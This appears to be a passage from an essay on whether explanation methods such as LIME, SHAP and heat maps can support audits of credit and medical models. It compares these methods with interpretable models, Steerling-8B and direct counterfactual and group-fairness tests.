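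Oliveira e Silva and colleagues suggest that people may find explanations easier to follow when each feature is treated separately. An analyst who sees four bars on a screen, but not the artificial cases used to calculate them, can't tell from the display whether the features really act separately.

Standard quality measures didn't predict which explanations people would find clear. One version had the best score on a common test of faithfulness, which adds features back in order of importance and measures how the model's certainty recovers. It also concentrated the importance on the fewest features, which designers often assume makes an explanation easier to read. But participants rated it confusing more often than average. An auditor who approved an explanation tool based on these measures still wouldn't know how the bank's staff would use it.

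### Clinicians and a biased model

Unlike the fraud study, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour and colleagues, JAMA, 2023) gave participants a deliberately flawed model to catch. In the study, 457 hospital clinicians in the United States assessed written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, each with a chest X-ray. They judged how likely it was that the patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease.

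The clinicians saw predictions from an ordinary model in some cases and from a systematically biased one in others. One such bias was towards diagnosing pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. About half of the clinicians also saw heat maps of the parts of the X-ray that had supposedly influenced the model. With the biased model, the maps marked areas unrelated to the disease, so a careful clinician had a chance to notice the bias.

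Without any help from a model, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The predictions changed this as follows:

| What the clinicians saw | Change in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 |
| Ordinary model with heat maps | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 |
| Biased model with heat maps | −9.1 |

The biased model's harm, a loss of 11.3 points, was much larger than the ordinary model's benefit. Heat maps reduced that loss by 2.3 points, with a margin of error from −2.7 to 7.2, so they may not have helped at all. Written cases can't fully reproduce a hospital ward, where a doctor can examine the patient again or ask a colleague. But even a 7.2-point improvement would fall well short of offsetting the loss, so a hospital shouldn't rely on heat maps and alert doctors to make a biased model safe.

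## Arguments for auditing with explanations, with simpler models or with direct tests

A bank could avoid the problems of explanation methods by using a model that people can read. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that high-stakes decisions should rely on such models because post-hoc explanations "must be wrong", as Sullivan reports in *SIDEs* (2024). Others defend explanations as useful simplifications or propose stricter checks on them. An auditor with query access can also test the model directly, without explanations.

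### Models that people can read

If a simple explanation matched a complex model on every possible input, it would itself be a simple model that makes the same decisions, and a bank could use it instead of the complex one. An explanation that is simpler than its model must therefore differ from it on some inputs. If the two agree about 90% of applicants, the explanation is wrong about one in ten, and applicants can't tell whether they are in that group.

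With a readable model, there is no such difference. Suppose a scorecard gives 1 point for each 200 of monthly debt payments and 3 points for each late payment, and the bank refuses anyone with more than 10 points. An applicant who pays 1,200 a month and has paid late twice gets 12 points. Without a baseline or altered records, the applicant can see that cutting their payments by 400 a month would bring them down to 10, and an auditor can see that the scorecard has no line for the branch code.

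Rudin's phrase describes LIME better than SHAP, because LIME fits a stand-in for the model, and the stand-in can give the wrong decision. A SHAP score of +11 is an average, which can be exactly right without matching any of the values averaged. An auditor makes a mistake by using that average to infer what a change in debt would do. The objection therefore applies to the inference rather than the score, but it still matters for SHAP because most audit questions need an inference of that kind.

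A readable model also doesn't show what its features stand in for. If the scorecard has a line for postcode, the auditor can see how much postcode counts, but not whether it is a proxy for race or for house prices.

The proposal is much easier to accept if readable models are nearly as accurate as complex ones. One reason to expect this for tabular data is that many different models often fit the same table about equally well, and the more of them there are, the more likely it is that one is simple. On the Boston Housing data, for example, the linear regression with products of features beat both the neural network and the random forest. But with 13 features, such a formula can have 91 weights, which is a lot to read, and this one gave absurd predictions for inputs unlike those in the data even though it was open to inspection.

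One table of house values is also weak evidence about credit. A bank can easily get better evidence by training a simple model and a complex one on its own loans and comparing their errors. If the difference is small, the bank has little reason to keep the complex model.

Text is harder, because nobody can write a short scorecard for it. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe Steerling-8B, a language model that their company, Guide Labs, designed to be interpretable. Just before choosing each word, the model passes its calculation through a layer of concepts. Each possible word's score is the exact sum of contributions from over 33,000 named concepts, from unnamed concepts that the model formed in training, and from a remainder.

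On seven standard tests, Steerling-8B averaged 51.6%. Six open models of similar size, first released between 2023 and early 2025, averaged 48.2% to 67.3%, but their developers used 2 to 16 times as much computation. After further training to follow instructions, Steerling-8B averaged 33.6% on six tests, while five similar models averaged 45.4%.

These gaps reflect both the performance lost to interpretability and the effect of less computation. To separate these effects, Madsen and colleagues trained smaller models with and without the concept layer, over a thousandfold range of computation. For models that predict the next word, they estimated from fitted curves that ten times the computation lowers the prediction loss by about 13% without the layer and 15% with it. The loss fell faster with the layer partly because the layer was disproportionately large in the smallest models, which hurt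 their performance. Still, the performance lost to the layer did not grow with scale, which counts against the common assumption that interpretability sacrifices more performance as models improve.

How much an auditor could read in Steerling-8B is less clear. By the developers' measure, about 88% of its output comes through the concept layer, but that includes unnamed concepts, which outnumber the named ones three to one. Removing the uninterpreted remainder hurt performance, so the developers kept it. They also warn that a concept can contain information its label doesn't mention. For example, a concept named "sports" might also contain information about gender, and an auditor searching for gender would see only "sports". The developers guarantee answers to particular questions about an output but don't claim that people can understand the whole model.

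Ordinary explanation methods can give a model inputs unlike those it was trained on. Steerling-8B's training addresses this problem by hiding words at random, so an auditor can remove a word and still give the model a familiar kind of input. The developers' own word scores are less well justified because they use integrated gradients, which also run the model at points partway between a hidden word and a real one, and the training included no such points.

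### Useful simplifications and misleading ones

The philosopher Will Fleisher argues that an explanation doesn't have to match its model exactly. Scientists explain the behaviour of gases with the ideal gas law, which assumes that the particles don't interact. Real particles do, but at low pressure and high temperature their interactions make almost no difference, and the false assumption helps by showing that they can be ignored. Philosophers call such a deliberate distortion an idealization. As Sullivan describes the argument, importance methods resemble such laws because they simplify the model, mark the features that made no difference, and focus on the pattern behind one decision.

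Sullivan accepts the comparison but notes that some idealizations fail. In 2021, the Dutch health institute RIVM built a model of nitrogen pollution. To save computation, the model treated nitrogen from roads as spreading only 5 kilometres, but nitrogen from farms as spreading much further. This put too much of the blame on farms, and the modellers later dropped the assumption. This case resembles an audit more than the gas law does, because the distortion shifted blame from one party to another.

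Sullivan sets four conditions for a good idealization:

- It serves a definite purpose that suits the situation, such as understanding a refusal or finding a way to reverse it.
- It belongs to an established way of simplifying that suits this purpose. For importance methods, Sullivan uses minimalist idealization, which may distort only what makes no difference to the result.
- It passes a test of whether it has kept to that limit.
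- The people who receive it understand what it is for and where it stops being reliable.

The third condition needs a precise test, and Sullivan considers three. Let $b$ be the bank's model and $e$ the explanation. The *map* rule requires the two to give the same output for every input:

$$b(x) = e(x) \quad \text{for all } x$$

LIME fails this rule. In a comparison Sullivan cites, the best method agreed with the original model about 85% of the time, and LIME often scored lower. Even perfect agreement wouldn't be enough, since two models can reach the same decisions for different reasons.

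The *elimination* rule looks at the features. If $I_e$ is the set of features that the explanation treats as irrelevant, removing any of them, alone or together, must leave the decision unchanged:

$$b(X - Y) = b(X) \quad \text{for all } Y \subseteq I_e$$

For the applicant with a missed payment and a court judgment, LIME with a narrow kernel width gives each sign a score close to zero. A reader might therefore treat both as irrelevant, but removing both would take the risk score from its maximum to its minimum. The explanation fails because it misrepresents two signs that together decide the score.

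The third rule, *prob*, relaxes either of the others by requiring it to hold only with a probability above some threshold. Sullivan thinks this may be enough for engineers looking for faults, but not for an applicant, who wants the actual reason for a refusal rather than the most probable one.

Sullivan concludes that LIME and SHAP fail as minimalist idealizations, but the evidence on elimination is indirect. Sullivan knew of no experiment that applied the elimination rule, and relied partly on models that researchers had built to deceive both methods. Such models show that the methods can fail, but not that they usually do. The similar-applicant test by Blattner and Spiess is closer to a direct test. By a probabilistic standard, SHAP did well on it, while LIME barely beat random choices on the complex models. But the test used real applicants, whose other features tend to vary with the four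 named ones, so a strict elimination test would probably be harder to pass.

Even an accurate method has trouble meeting the last condition. A physicist knows that the gas law breaks down at high pressure, but an applicant who reads "debt payments +11" doesn't know when the score stops being a good guide, and a refusal letter rarely has room to explain it.

### Checking explanations against other evidence

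*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) argues that an approximate explanation can lead to knowledge if researchers state its limits and then test what it suggests. Oh also points out that human experts often explain their judgements after the fact, without access to everything that produced them, and nobody proposes to ignore experts for that reason. A model is easier to investigate than an expert because researchers can examine its internal states.

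Oh's main example is a study of pancreatic tissue from people with type 2 diabetes. Researchers trained networks to recognise the disease, then used importance maps to see which parts of the tissue influenced the predictions. The maps for the most accurate network highlighted nerve structures and two types of hormone-producing cell other than the insulin-producing cells that diabetes research has traditionally emphasised. The maps also led the researchers to measure the distance between clusters of hormone-producing cells and fat cells. This distance was significantly shorter in people with diabetes, after the researchers adjusted for age, sex and body mass index.

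The finding doesn't depend on the maps being faithful, because the measured distances would be just as valid if the maps had marked the fat cells by mistake. For the same reason, the measurements can't show that the network used the distance. They confirm a claim about tissue, but an auditor usually needs to confirm a claim about a model. Evidence about diabetes or lending can't establish whether a particular model uses the postcode.

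Explanations can also be accurate enough for science but not for an audit. Suppose a bank's explanations are right for 95% of 2,000 refused applicants. An economist could still learn from them why the bank usually refuses people. But 100 applicants would have letters with false reasons, and any one of those letters might determine the outcome of a complaint.

Errors are a bigger problem when a party gains from them, because it can search for them. If each combination of settings has a 5% chance of hiding the model's use of postcode, and the bank tries 20 combinations whose errors are independent, the chance that at least one will hide it is 64%. A scientist may be tempted to do the same, but rival laboratories can repeat the scientist's work. Applicants usually can't repeat the bank's analysis, because they have no access to its model.

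Oh limits the defence to scientific uses of models that researchers can access and does not specify how close an approximation has to be. The general principle can still apply to audits if the outside evidence is about the model, such as a direct test of a feature with a high score.

### What an explanation should match, and how often it is wrong

Watson (2022), in *Conceptual challenges for interpretable machine learning*, objects that people who demand faithful explanations often don't specify what the explanations should be faithful to. In a well-known case, a model for assessing pneumonia patients predicted a low risk of death for those with asthma. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, so doctors sent these patients straight to intensive care, where the extra attention lowered their death rate. An explanation that gives asthma a protective role is faithful to the model but would be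 disastrous as medical advice.

An auditor deciding whether a hospital can safely use the model needs that absurd explanation. An explanation that agreed better with medical knowledge would hide the model's fault. Watson therefore recommends marginal sampling for audits and conditional sampling for learning about the world. This is sensible when auditing the use of a recorded attribute, but a proxy audit depends on facts about both the model and the population. No single explanation can accurately represent everything the auditor needs to know about both.

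Watson also complains that explanations come without error rates. Following the philosopher Deborah Mayo, Watson argues that passing a test supports a claim only if the claim would probably have failed the test had it been false. LIME and SHAP software typically gives a score without indicating how often such scores mislead. Watson suggests that developers should at least show how each feature's score and its standard error change as the neighbourhood around the case grows. This would have been useful for the applicant with two warning signs, whose LIME scores depend heavily on the neighbourhood's width.

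A standard error covers only part of the problem, as Watson acknowledges. Changing the reference group can change an exact SHAP score, even though the standard error is zero in both cases. Watson also expects the uncertainty to grow when features are strongly correlated. The software may not show this for a single fixed model, because any effect of the random starting weights appears only when someone retrains the model.

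A feature importance score can't have a useful error rate until someone turns it into a claim that could be false, such as "this model ignores postcodes". The experiments with planted flaws turn scores into such claims, so they can supply the missing error rates for models like those they tested.

### Requiring different methods to agree

An auditor might use several methods in case one misleads. Sullivan suggests combining LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanations, as chemists combine incompatible models of molecular bonds. This could make deception harder, because in one study an attack designed for LIME failed against SHAP. But an attack designed for SHAP also affected LIME, and someone would still have to decide how to weigh conflicting answers.

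Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, turn the idea into a formal requirement. Let $E_1(z)$ and $E_2(z)$ be two methods' explanations of the same prediction $z$, converted to a common form. The distance $d$ between them must stay below a chosen tolerance:

$$d\bigl(E_1(z),\, E_2(z)\bigr) < \varepsilon$$

Very different predictions should also usually get different explanations. Without this condition, two methods that always highlighted the middle of an image would pass.

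The value of agreement between methods depends on whether their errors are independent. Suppose each of two methods misses a proxy in 20% of the models that use one. Both will miss it in only 4% of those models if their errors are independent, but in 20% if they fail for the same reason, and their agreement will still make the auditor more confident. LIME and SHAP both rely on altered records, so their errors are unlikely to be independent.

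Schuster and Boge recognise that explanation methods may all agree and still be wrong. They therefore require each method to pass a separate test first. To pass, it must give similar explanations for similar cases or models and different explanations for different ones. Some popular methods fail, including many that produce saliency maps of images, because their maps look much the same when the network's parameters are random.

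Passing both tests is still weak evidence that an explanation is right. If the baseline applicant already has a missed payment, SHAP and integrated gradients agree that neither warning sign matters. An auditor who concluded that the model ignores both signs would be wrong, and the proposed tests would miss the error because they vary the cases and the models but not the baseline. Requiring agreement can also lead an auditor to reject correct scores, because methods such as SHAP and gradients measure different things.

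Schuster and Boge's proposal is purely conceptual, and they leave it to future experiments to show how often explanations that pass the tests are correct. Until then, an auditor can reasonably use the tests to reject a method, but not to certify that an explanation is correct.

### Testing the model directly

An auditor who can run a model has an advantage over almost everyone else who studies causes. A medical researcher can't observe the same patient both with and without a treatment, and can never be sure they have accounted for every other difference between patients. Watson points out that an auditor faces neither problem if the model stays fixed, always gives the same output for the same input, and can be queried freely. If the auditor changes one entry in an application, any difference in the output is the effect of that change.

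A direct test takes only two runs of the model per applicant, far fewer than exact SHAP needs. Its result has a plain meaning, such as "changing the postcode reversed 14 of 500 refusals", and the auditor can calculate a margin of error for it. If the test needs an altered record, the auditor can check whether such a person could exist, whereas a SHAP score averages over thousands of altered records that nobody inspects.

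The altered person may still be unrealistic. Watson imagines a patient whom a model diagnoses with a rare disease. Lowering the patient's recorded heart rate changes the diagnosis, so heart rate caused the model's prediction. But heart rate may be tied to other measurements, and a patient with a lower heart rate and the same other readings may be biologically impossible. The test still shows how the model behaves, but the result may not apply to any patient the model will assess.

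An auditor who changes a protected attribute must also decide what else should change with it. If the auditor switches an applicant's recorded sex from female to male but leaves her part-time hours alone, a model that ignores the sex field and penalises part-time work will pass. If the auditor also raises the hours to the average for men, the same model may fail, but the test then counts every effect of working hours as an effect of sex. The right version depends on whether the bank may legitimately consider hours, which no experiment on the model can settle. The auditor cannot switch sex or race at all if the model has no field for it.

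Comparing outcomes by group avoids artificial people, since it uses only real decisions. It also detects harm that comes through proxies, and some rules, such as New York City's for hiring tools, ask for exactly these figures. What it can't show is the cause of a gap. Consider two banks whose refusals depend on debt:

| | Bank 1, group 0 | Bank 1, group 1 | Bank 2, group 0 | Bank 2, group 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
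| Share of applicants with high debts | 25% | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Refused, among those with high debts | 60% | 60% | 60% | 70% |
| Refused, among those with low debts | 20% | 20% | 20% | 30% |
| Refused overall | 30% | 40% | 40% | 40% |

Bank 1 treats the two groups alike at each level of debt but refuses group 1 more often overall. Bank 2 refuses group 1 more often at each level of debt, although its overall refusal rates for the two groups are equal. An auditor who looked only at the overall rates in the bottom row would suspect Bank 1 of treating similar applicants differently, when Bank 2 is the one that does.

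An auditor can address this by comparing applicants with similar debts, incomes and so on, but the result then depends on which features the auditor includes. If the auditor matches people on all six of the bank's features, including postcode, no gap can remain, because the model gives the same prediction to any two people with the same six values. Even a model that used postcode purely as a stand-in for race would pass this test.

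Matching also has a statistical limit. Watson cites a proof about tests of whether two things are related when other features are held constant. Any such test that raises false alarms at most 5% of the time will detect some real relationships no more than 5% of the time. This kind of direct test therefore has a worst case much like the one Bilodeau and colleagues proved for SHAP, though Watson adds that many of these tests work well on real data. Comparing overall approval rates avoids this problem but answers the cruder question.

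The auditor must also choose which statistical definition of fairness to test. Dozens exist, and most of the popular ones conflict except in trivial cases, so a bank could pass one test and fail another even if both were done correctly.

The two kinds of direct test can offset some of each other's weaknesses. To examine whether postcode acts as a proxy for race, the auditor can first change only the postcode in real applications and record how much risk the model adds for each district, then compare districts with similar house prices but different racial make-up. If the model consistently adds more risk where more members of one group live, house prices can't fully explain the pattern, although some other difference between the districts might.
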